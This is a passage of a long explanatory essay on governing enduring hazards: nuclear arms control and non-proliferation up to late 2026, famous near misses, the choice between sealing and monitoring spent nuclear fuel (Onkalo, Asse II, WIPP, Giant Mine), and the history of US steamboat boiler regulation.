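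In North Korea, the inspectors found the deception in time. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples showed several operations, so it might have had more plutonium than it declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production, but it collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused the country of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

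Fourteen years passed between the discovery and the test, so detection came early enough, but governments had no agreed way to force North Korea to comply. The NPT has no penalties of its own. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Baruch had wanted to remove that veto in 1946. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running estimate of the world's arsenals, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that North Korea has about 60 assembled warheads.

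Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for selling nuclear equipment. Those rules did not stop a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan from selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

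### How many weapons, and in how many hands

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen by 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. The figures are estimates because most governments keep their numbers secret.

| Country | First nuclear test | Estimated warheads, early 2026 | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
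| Russia | 1949 | 5,420 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 1964 | 620 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | 370 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| Britain | 1952 | 225 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 1974 | 190 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | Never joined |
| Israel | None confirmed | 90 | Never joined |
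| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | Announced withdrawal in 2003 |

Kristensen and colleagues point out that by far the largest part of the fall in warhead numbers came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, although officials often credit arms control agreements. The total still goes down each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for military use has started to rise. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimated it at 9,745 in January 2026, about 130 more than a year before. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on high alert.

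The small number of countries with nuclear weapons is the more surprising success. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975, six countries had tested a bomb, and Israel had probably built one. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The comparison slightly overstates the system's success, because Kennedy was warning of what might happen if governments did nothing, and his advisers had counted countries that could build a bomb as well as those that wanted one.

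Several countries have given up nuclear weapons or their efforts to build them. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan ended weapons programmes or plans, the last two under heavy American pressure. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. In November 2026, President Donald Trump said that once a country has nuclear weapons "it's very hard not to have them" (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and given them up. It dismantled six bombs around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991.

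### Two close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface dropped small practice charges as a signal. The submarine carried a nuclear-armed torpedo, which the Americans did not know. Naval records and later Soviet testimony support both the use of the charges and the presence of the torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but it seems never to have reached the crew.

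The most famous part of the story comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, who recalled many years later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Orlov said Savitsky calmed down after talking to Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who was also aboard. Other veterans doubted his account. In his own account, from 1997, Arkhipov focused on a different moment, after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. Historians also dispute whether Savitsky could have used the torpedo without permission from Moscow. His orders required it, but it is unclear whether anything on board would have physically stopped him.

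The second case happened on 26 September 1983, when tension between Moscow and Washington was high. A Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the warning centre, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had faults. Investigators later found that the satellite had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. A retired Soviet general who had been responsible for the system confirmed the false alarm in the 1990s.

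The false alarm is well established, but historians dispute how close it came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch anything, and a report of an attack would have gone to his superiors. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Petrov's superiors would have wanted more evidence before responding. Within minutes, ground radar would have shown that no missiles were coming. But Soviet leaders in 1983 feared a surprise attack, and waiting for the radar would have used up most of the time they had to respond.

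In 1983 there were several checks between the false alarm and a launch, and the first one worked. In 1962 the message about signals was supposed to prevent a misunderstanding, but it failed. If Orlov remembered correctly, avoiding disaster then depended on a conversation between tired men in a hot submarine.

### The agreements in late 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their long-range weapons in 1972. A 1987 treaty eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and together the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors watched. But the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia is now fielding a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, which it has already fired at Ukraine without a nuclear warhead.

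New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could visit bases up to 18 times a year, pick a missile and count its warheads while a cover hid their design. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

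Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, since it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports this view along with that of a former American negotiator, Lynn Rusten, who thought the treaty's end removed a useful foundation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said they would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. By August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant was reporting that the two countries were not discussing the subject.

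Nobody can easily check such a promise now. Kristensen and Korda note that the declarations required by New START, a main source of public data on both arsenals, have ended. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 1,796 deployed long-range warheads. This is above the treaty limit but does not show that Russia broke it, because the estimate includes all the weapons stored at bomber bases, while New START counted each bomber as one warhead.

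On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their countries' first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that they set no deadline or format and did not commit to a new treaty. The 1985 statement was just as vague, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* points out that treaties followed it in 1987 and 1991. This time the dialogue would include China, which has about 620 warheads, far fewer than the other two. China wants them to make deep cuts before it accepts limits, which revives the old dispute over which steps should come first, with the United States and Russia now both ahead.

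#### A third failed review

NPT members met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 and failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) identifies a dispute over a sentence about Iran as an important cause. The United States insisted that the document say Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Diplomats had already cut all mention of North Korea's programme and a direct call for talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

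The conference's president called a third failure disastrous. Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes, because one such dispute caused the deadlock in 2015, 2022 and 2026. The 2015 failure was over a conference on the Middle East zone promised in 1995. The treaty's obligations continue without a final document, but if its members cannot agree on how to describe the treaty's problems, they are unlikely to correct them.

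#### Iran's missing uranium

In June 2025 the IAEA was able to report that Iran had 440.9 kg of nearly weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 60 per cent. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would have had to enrich it further, to about 90 per cent, for a typical weapon. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

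According to the agency's report of 13 November 2026, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for new inspections, and declared that agreement void in November. A second war began in February 2026. In September 2026 inspectors were able to visit the Bushehr power station but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The board referred Iran to the Security Council that month. When the Council met, Russia and China opposed putting the matter on the agenda.

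The agency no longer knows where the uranium is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) adds that the agency never learned the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it was due to inspect on the day the attacks began. The agency's inability to check is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything, and Iran denies wanting a bomb. The strikes may have set Iran's programme back by destroying equipment, but they also ended nearly all independent knowledge of what remained. Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence how large the danger is.

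#### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not taken effect because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 named countries that must ratify it. The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Yet countries have mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Only North Korea is known to have tested since the late 1990s.

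Floyd says a worldwide monitoring network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it picked up every test North Korea declared. He told Kommersant that the network is more than 90 per cent complete and that Russia still runs its 32 stations and sends their data to Vienna. About 250 experts have practised on-site inspections in Namibia, but they cannot carry out a real one until the treaty takes effect.

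Small nuclear tests are harder to detect, especially in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, and late in 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. The United States has since set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled nuclear test would look like (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Better detection matters because a false accusation could end the testing moratorium as easily as a real test.

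### Management, deterrence or luck

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which people usually credit to careful management, fear of retaliation or luck. The record includes how many countries have nuclear weapons, how many weapons they have and whether anyone uses them, and part of the disagreement comes from treating these as one thing.

The best evidence that management works is how few countries have nuclear weapons. Safeguards gave countries some assurance that their neighbours were not secretly getting ahead of them, and made it harder to build a bomb quietly. But the NPT was not the only reason the number stayed low. Germany, Japan and South Korea could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them with its own. If they stopped believing that promise, they would have more reason to build their own weapons, and the treaty's inspections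 could not remove that reason.

Deterrence is the usual explanation for the absence of war between the great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for over forty years but never fought openly, and leaders on both sides said they feared escalation. Deterrence explains other cases less well. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, even though their opponents had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes such restraint to an informal taboo against using them.

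Fear of retaliation does little to prevent accidents, and may cause them. Governments keep missiles on alert so they can be launched before a surprise attack destroys them, which leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied American records in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many more accidents and near misses than the military's reputation for safety suggested. Safety measures caused some of them, because each added device or procedure created new ways to fail.

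The argument from luck starts with these near misses. If there were ten serious close calls, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be about 60 per cent, so survival would be unsurprising. If each had a 20 per cent chance, the figure would be about 11 per cent, and luck would be the natural explanation. Nobody knows how risky each close call was, and eighty-one years without nuclear use are too few to tell. The dispute over Petrov is about how likely his incident was to end in nuclear war.

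Luck and management can both help explain why no nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945. A better-managed system needs less luck, and some of the best improvements came from close calls. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, and both superpowers later added locks and codes to their weapons. The record rules out a strong claim for any one explanation, and it doesn't support the idea that the danger has been fading by itself. Most of the fall in warheads came in one decade of unusually good relations, and the decline has now nearly stopped.

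Deterrence also requires continual work. Missiles age, and the tritium gas that boosts many warheads decays by about 5 per cent a year, so technicians must keep replacing it. The American Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970. Kristensen and Korda report that its replacement is at least four years late and 81 per cent over its original cost, and that crews will have to keep the old missiles working until at least 2050.

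## Should a lasting hazard be sealed away or watched?

Governments need technicians to keep missiles working, but radioactive waste only has to stay where it is, so a society might be able to bury it well enough that nobody has to look after it again. But spent fuel, the used uranium from a power station, remains dangerous for longer than any government has lasted, so engineers and regulators have had to decide how much to rely on people who will live long after them.

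Protection from a lasting hazard can come from passive safety or institutional control. Passive safety comes from materials, geology or design and needs no one to act. Institutional control depends on people and organisations to provide guards, inspections, records and land-use rules. Most spent fuel is still in temporary stores that need institutional control. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 but has not found a burial site. It has sixteen surface stores for its most radioactive waste, according to dpa-AFX's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026).

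### Onkalo, from the inside out

Finland has gone furthest towards replacing control with passive safety. The waste company Posiva built a network of tunnels, called Onkalo, for the spent fuel from Finland's two nuclear power stations. The tunnels are 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock beside the Olkiluoto power station, on the west coast.

The first barrier is the fuel itself, ceramic pellets that dissolve very slowly in oxygen-free water. After the fuel has cooled in pools for 20 to 50 years, workers will seal it in canisters. OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* describes each canister as a load-bearing cast-iron core inside a copper shell 5 centimetres thick that resists corrosion. A canister for the two older Olkiluoto reactors weighs 24.5 tonnes.

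Each canister will go into its own hole in a tunnel floor. A boring machine drilled the first hole in August 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026). The hole took about 10 hours to drill and is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide. Workers will surround the canister with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and so closes small gaps without anyone's help. As NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* explains, the clay also limits how much groundwater reaches the canister and protects it when the rock shifts. Workers will then fill the tunnel with more clay and plug its mouth, to keep the clay around the canister from swelling out of the hole and the tunnel from becoming a channel for water.

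The last barrier is the rock, which separates the waste from people, weather and future ice sheets. Groundwater at this depth moves slowly and contains almost no oxygen, so the copper should last. None of the barriers needs a pump, a power supply or a guard. For radioactive material to reach the surface, water would have to get through the clay, corrode the copper, dissolve the fuel, and carry the material back through the clay and up through hundreds of metres of rock.

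STUK, Finland's nuclear safety authority, stresses that safety depends on the canister, clay and rock together rather than on any one of them. But damage to one barrier can weaken another. If flowing water washed away some of the clay, more sulphide could reach the canister and corrode its copper.

World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* reports that the repository is meant to be safe for at least 100,000 years and perhaps a million. Nobody can run a test that long, so engineers combine computer models with evidence from nature. At Cigar Lake in Canada, a rich body of uranium ore has lain under clay more than 400 metres down for about 1.3 billion years, with no sign of it at the surface. Rock and clay can therefore hold uranium for a very long time, but surviving deposits can't tell us how often they do, because any that dissolved long ago are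 no longer there to study.

Scientists also disagree about the copper. Some Swedish researchers have argued that it corrodes faster in oxygen-free water than the design assumes. In 2018 a Swedish court said it needed more evidence on this before it could support a similar repository at Forsmark. The Swedish government approved that project in 2022, after further studies.

#### Licensed but still empty

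On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government gave Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository. The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). No fuel has gone underground yet, because the nuclear regulator, STUK, must first inspect the plant. In August Posiva hoped to be ready by the end of the year (American Nuclear Society, *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment*, 2026), but it now gives no detailed schedule. In a November test, it moved an empty transport cask to the plant where workers will fill the canisters. Another test will follow, but it has no date yet (World Nuclear News, *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant*, 2026).

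The review took more than four years, partly because Posiva changed its design during it. *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, published by the regulator STUK in December 2025, explains that Posiva had switched to a different clay and still had to show how the new one would affect long-term safety. STUK was evidently willing to delay a national project, but Posiva was still changing one of the main barriers after four decades of preparation.

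At the planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, 3,300 canisters would take 55 years. Posiva nevertheless expects to continue into the 2120s, because the newest reactor began regular operation only in 2023 and its last fuel will have to cool for decades. Workers will then fill and close the tunnels, and responsibility for the fuel will pass to the state. Onkalo therefore needs about a century of institutional control before it can do without it. Posiva must submit a new safety assessment within ten years. The licence it applied for ends in 2070 and will have to be renewed to cover the last fifty years.

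### The 100-year rule

US operators usually bury low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated filters, tools and hospital waste, in trenches within 30 metres of the surface. eCFR's *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1982), the government's online text of the regulation, requires the public body that owns a closed site to control access, monitor the surroundings and carry out minor upkeep. But under section 61.59(b), the site's designers may not rely on these controls "for more than 100 years" after the owner takes over.

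When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed the rule in *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1981), it judged that people should rely on government institutions to carry out active controls, such as patrols and fences, for no more than a century. It had held four regional workshops in 1980 with states, companies and public interest groups, and found them especially useful for settling this point. The limit is therefore a considered judgement, not a calculation from records of how long institutions last.

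Under the rule, designers cannot assume that anyone will still be guarding the site after a century. The guards may stay longer, and the Commission expected records and government ownership of the land to continue. Designers must plan for what the regulation calls an "inadvertent intruder", someone who builds a house or farms there without knowing about the waste. The 1981 proposal limited this person's dose to 500 millirem a year, somewhat less than the roughly 620 that an average American now receives from all sources, including medical scans. The Commission did not try to protect people who dig into the site on purpose, such as archaeologists.

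The rule then sorts waste by how fast it decays. Class A and B waste decays to an acceptable hazard to the intruder within 100 years. Class C waste takes longer, so the operator has to bury it at least 5 metres down or under a barrier that lasts 500 years. Waste too radioactive for Class C generally has to go somewhere deeper.

A century of institutional control is long enough for most of the caesium-137 in reactor waste to decay, but it makes almost no difference to plutonium-239. Caesium-137, a common component of the waste, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about 10 per cent is left after a century and 0.001 per cent after 500 years. Class C waste may contain up to 4,600 curies of it per cubic metre (the curie is a unit of radioactivity), which falls to less than a twentieth of a curie after 500 years, when the barrier may fail. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years,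 so 99.7 per cent of it is left after a century.

Controls can also fail much sooner. In 1953 a chemical company sold its filled dump at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, to the local school board for one dollar, with a warning in the deed about the buried chemicals. The board opened a school there within two years. Builders put houses beside the dump, and in 1978 the authorities began moving families away.

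### Planning for failure

In *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), the National Academies examined the same problem on a larger scale, at the places where the United States had made and tested nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy expected 109 of 144 such sites to remain hazardous enough after clean-up to need long-term care. The National Academies committee advised planners to assume that many barriers and stewardship measures would eventually fail, and that much of what scientists then believed about how waste behaves could be wrong.

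Part of its evidence was the short record and known weaknesses of institutional controls such as deed restrictions, fences and zoning rules. These depend on local officials who may not know why a rule exists, and on budgets that must also cover more visible needs. The rest concerned science. At Hanford in Washington State, officials had long maintained that waste from leaking tanks would stay in the dry soil far above the water table. By the late 1990s they had to accept that some had reached the groundwater.

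The committee preferred first to remove or destroy contamination where possible, because whatever stayed behind would need barriers to contain it or people to watch it, and both could fail. Where waste had to remain, the committee wanted several overlapping protections and regular reviews of whether they still worked.

In the later dispute, people who favour burial can cite the doubts this study raises about institutions, while their opponents can cite those it raises about barriers. The study doesn't support either a sealed site that nobody ever checks or a store that becomes dangerous as soon as its guards leave.

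### Rolling stewardship

The best-known case for continued watching comes from Gordon Edwards, a mathematician who leads the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a group critical of nuclear power. Under his alternative, which he calls rolling stewardship, each generation would keep the waste in strong packages that people can inspect, repair and retrieve. Perhaps every twenty years, it would formally hand the waste to its successors, along with the records, skills and money to look after it.

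Edwards regards a sealed repository as abandonment. He argues that once the tunnels are full, people will forget the waste, and if it leaks, they may not notice or know what they are dealing with. If the packages stayed within reach, people could repair a leak. He proposes stewardship as an interim measure until somebody finds a way to destroy the waste or make it harmless, and he wants the industry to stop producing more in the meantime.

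The proposal copes well with gaps in knowledge because its packages need to last only until the next inspection. Nobody has to predict how copper will behave for 100,000 years, and later engineers can use methods that don't exist yet. The proposal is less well protected against war, poverty and indifference. If each handover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that every handover succeeds is 95 per cent over a thousand years but under 1 per cent over 100,000 years.

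This calculation is too pessimistic if a careful generation can repair the damage left by a careless one, and too optimistic if failures come in clusters, as they would after the collapse of a state. The most important factor is how much harm the waste does while nobody is in charge. Dry fuel in a thick concrete cask could survive a few decades of neglect, but a cooling pool needs water and working pumps, and could become dangerous within days or weeks without them.

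### Failures at Asse II and in New Mexico

The Asse II salt mine in Lower Saxony, Germany, took in about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste between 1967 and 1978. It was officially a research mine, but the operator did not intend to remove the drums. Miners had already dug close to the edge of the salt, and two neighbouring mines had flooded decades earlier. Groundwater has flowed into Asse II since 1988, at around 12 cubic metres a day. In 2013 the German parliament passed a law requiring the waste to be removed if this can be done safely. The operator had aimed to begin in 2033, after building a new shaft and remote-controlled machines that can lift damaged drums.

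Edwards's supporters can fairly cite Asse, where experts called a site safe and made their mistake very hard to reverse. Supporters of deep disposal reply that officials chose a worn-out mine because it was available, and that no regulator would license such a site now. Both points are true, but they rely on hindsight, since experts in 1967 also thought they knew enough.

Asse also counts against watching. People worked in the mine throughout, and for years the operator pumped brine contaminated with caesium into deeper parts of it. The public learned of this only in 2008, and the government then put a different agency in charge. The staff had found the contamination, but that helped little until outsiders could see the measurements and make the operator act.

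The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which opened in 1999, is a purpose-built repository for plutonium-contaminated waste from the American weapons programme, about 655 metres down in a thick bed of salt. On 14 February 2014 a drum burst there. Workers at Los Alamos, where the waste came from, had packed it with an organic cat litter to absorb liquid, and the litter reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. A monitor detected radiation in the air and the ventilation switched to filters, but a little plutonium and americium leaked past them to the surface. Tests found low-level contamination in 22 workers. The plant did not accept waste again for about three years.

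A badly packed drum and weak supervision caused this accident, in a mine that was open and staffed. The salt did not fail. A sealed repository would have had no ventilation shaft to carry the dust up, but sealing would also have hidden the burst drum, and others like it, from the people who later corrected the packing. The accident is most relevant to Onkalo's first hundred years, when workers will be moving canisters underground while others excavate nearby.

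### Giant Mine and the price of perpetual care

Some waste, such as arsenic, never decays. Giant Mine, just outside Yellowknife in Canada's Northwest Territories, produced gold from 1948 to 2004. Roasting the ore gave off arsenic trioxide, a poisonous dust that dissolves in water. The mine's operators stored 237,000 tonnes of it in underground chambers, relying partly on permafrost to keep them dry, but the mining helped to thaw the ground. The owner went bankrupt in 1999, leaving the federal government responsible for the arsenic.

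The government plans to freeze the chambers and the rock around them with thermosyphons, sealed tubes of gas that need no electricity and carry heat out of the ground whenever the air is colder. These passive devices are not a permanent solution, because the tubes wear out, Yellowknife's climate is warming, and somebody must keep pumping and treating the mine's water. If this care stopped, the ground would thaw slowly, so people would have years to notice and respond.

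The regional environmental review board objected to the plan to keep the waste at Giant Mine frozen indefinitely. On its recommendation, the federal government accepted in 2014 that freezing would be an interim measure for at most 100 years, with an independent review every 20 years. An oversight board now pays for research into a permanent solution that would not need people to maintain it. The century is a deadline for finding that solution, whereas in the American rule on low-level waste it is the longest that designers may count on people to manage a site.

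The review board also required the government to study options for long-term funding, including a trust fund that would receive several years' money in advance, but it did not create a fund. Canada had been paying for the site out of ordinary government budgets, which a later parliament can cut. In 2022, the federal government estimated that the project would cost $4.38 billion up to 2038, before most of the long-term care begins.

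Suppose that care of the hazard costs $10 million a year and a fund earns 2 per cent a year after inflation. The fund would need $431 million to pay for a century and $500 million to pay for ever. Covering all the years after the first century adds only $69 million, because that money can grow for a century before it is needed. Keeping the fund intact is harder. If it earned 1 per cent instead of 2, paying for ever would take $1 billion. A government in financial trouble could also spend the whole fund.

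American regulators had a similar gap in their authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1981 that it had no power to make operators guarantee the cost of care once a site had passed to its public owner. It instead asked the operator and the owner to make a binding agreement before any waste arrived.

### Telling people who will not know our languages

Whether people seal waste or watch it, later generations are safer if they know where it is. In the early 1980s the US Department of Energy assembled the Human Interference Task Force, a group of engineers and social scientists, to work out how to keep people from digging into a repository over the next 10,000 years, about twice as long as writing has existed.

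One of its members, the linguist Thomas Sebeok, doubted that any message would stay readable that long. He proposed a relay, in which each message would include a request that readers rewrite it in their own language after a few generations. He also proposed an "atomic priesthood", a self-renewing body of experts who would keep others away with legends and rituals. The priesthood would have to last as long as the hazard, so the plan would depend on an institution, which the warnings were supposed to make unnecessary. It would also have to deceive the people it protected.

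Experts who advised on the New Mexico site a decade later sketched huge fields of stone spikes, meant to frighten people who could not read. But frightening monuments may attract visitors, as the pyramids did, and robbers emptied most of Egypt's royal tombs despite the curses on some of them.

Japan's tsunami stones provide some evidence about more modest warnings. Hundreds of them stand along the north-east coast, inscribed with the height of past tsunamis or instructions to flee. In the hamlet of Aneyoshi, a stone from the 1930s carries an instruction not to build below it. The residents obeyed, and the 2011 wave stopped short of their houses. In many other places, people had built below the old marks. The inscriptions were still legible, and the main difference was whether a community had kept treating them as a rule.

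The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, continued work on this problem from 2011 to 2018 in a project on records, knowledge and memory. It collected 35 ways of preserving awareness, from archives and land registers to time capsules, art and local traditions, and concluded that no single one would be enough. It advised each repository to prepare a short "key information file" for general readers and to store copies in many places, backed by a larger set of technical records. Unlike Sebeok, the agency wanted later people to understand the site well enough to make their own decisions about it.

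The rock at Olkiluoto contains no ore worth mining, so Finland relies more on people having no reason to dig there than on warnings. The licence still requires Posiva to store the essential data for the state.

### A burden or a choice

The ethical case for sealing is that the people who used the electricity should pay for the waste. A 1997 international convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste commits its members to avoid placing undue burdens on later generations. People in 2300 will not have benefited from a reactor that closed in 2080, or had any say in whether it ran. They may also be poorer than people today, or at war.

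Some argue for keeping the waste within reach because sealing the tunnels would impose a decision on later generations without their consent. Those generations may know how to destroy the waste, want the remaining uranium and plutonium as fuel, or discover that the copper is failing.

These positions are closer than they sound. Sealing makes retrieval expensive but not impossible, because anyone able to build the Onkalo repository could dig it up again if they knew it was there. In 1988 Sweden's advisory council on nuclear waste proposed that a repository should make later controls and repairs unnecessary without making them impossible. French law requires its planned deep repository to remain reversible for at least a century. Canada's official plan also ends in a deep repository, but allows for long monitoring and for retrieving the waste.

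The remaining disagreement is about what should happen if a generation does nothing. An accessible store gives people a choice, but it also obliges them to keep paying for guards and repairs, and those who refuse or forget endanger themselves and their neighbours. A sealed repository gives them less choice but requires much less upkeep. This is a strong reason to eventually seal waste that will outlast every existing state, but a much weaker reason to seal it soon, while a working government can afford to monitor the first canisters. The Finns who will close Onkalo in the 2120s will have a century of measurements that nobody has today, and they could still decide to remove the canisters.

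## How have boilers, aircraft and genetic engineering been governed for generations?

Finland can bury its spent nuclear fuel because it has no further use for it. Steam boilers, airliners and genetically engineered bacteria were also dangerous, but people wanted to keep using them. Engineers, inspectors and scientists reduced these dangers with rules that their successors still enforce and rewrite.

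### Why steamboats blew up

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, aboard the *Washington* on the Ohio River. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) cites a count from the time of 233 explosions and 2,563 deaths between 1818 and 1848. A modern review put the deaths at 2,221. About four-fifths were on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries.

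Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why. The flues that carried hot gas through the boiler lay only about an inch below the water's surface, and the pumps that refilled the boiler ran off the main engine, so they stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at landings to save time, so the water boiled away and the bare metal overheated and weakened. Crews also had good reason to run at high pressure, because they needed sudden bursts of power to keep a boat off the rocks in a strong current. Engineers habitually disabled safety valves that got in the way.

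In 1830 nobody understood well why boilers exploded. A common theory was that the boiler split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. That year the US Treasury agreed to pay about $1,500 for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a society of mechanics and scientists in Philadelphia. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the investigators built small test boilers and blew some of them up in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as surely as a sudden one. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers read it.

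#### A weak law and a stronger one

In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, possibly more, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law within months. The law required an inspection every six months but set no standard for it. The inspector's only pay for this work was the $5 the owner gave him for each visit, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Congress also relied on lawsuits, and the law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

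In 1852 the U.S. Congress created the Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors no longer depended on owners' fees for their income. Under the new law, they filled each boiler with water once a year and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak boiler would leak or split without releasing steam. They also licensed pilots and engineers. The law required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and it barred officials from issuing a passenger steamboat's papers until the boat met the rules, so a boat that failed inspection could not legally sail.

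In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John G. Burke wrote that with these laws, public anger and expert advice overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Langlois and his co-authors tested part of this account with new estimates of river traffic. Multiplying their yearly rates by these traffic estimates gives the following totals for explosions on the western rivers.

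| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 19 |
| 1858–60 (three years) | 18 | 346 | 42 |

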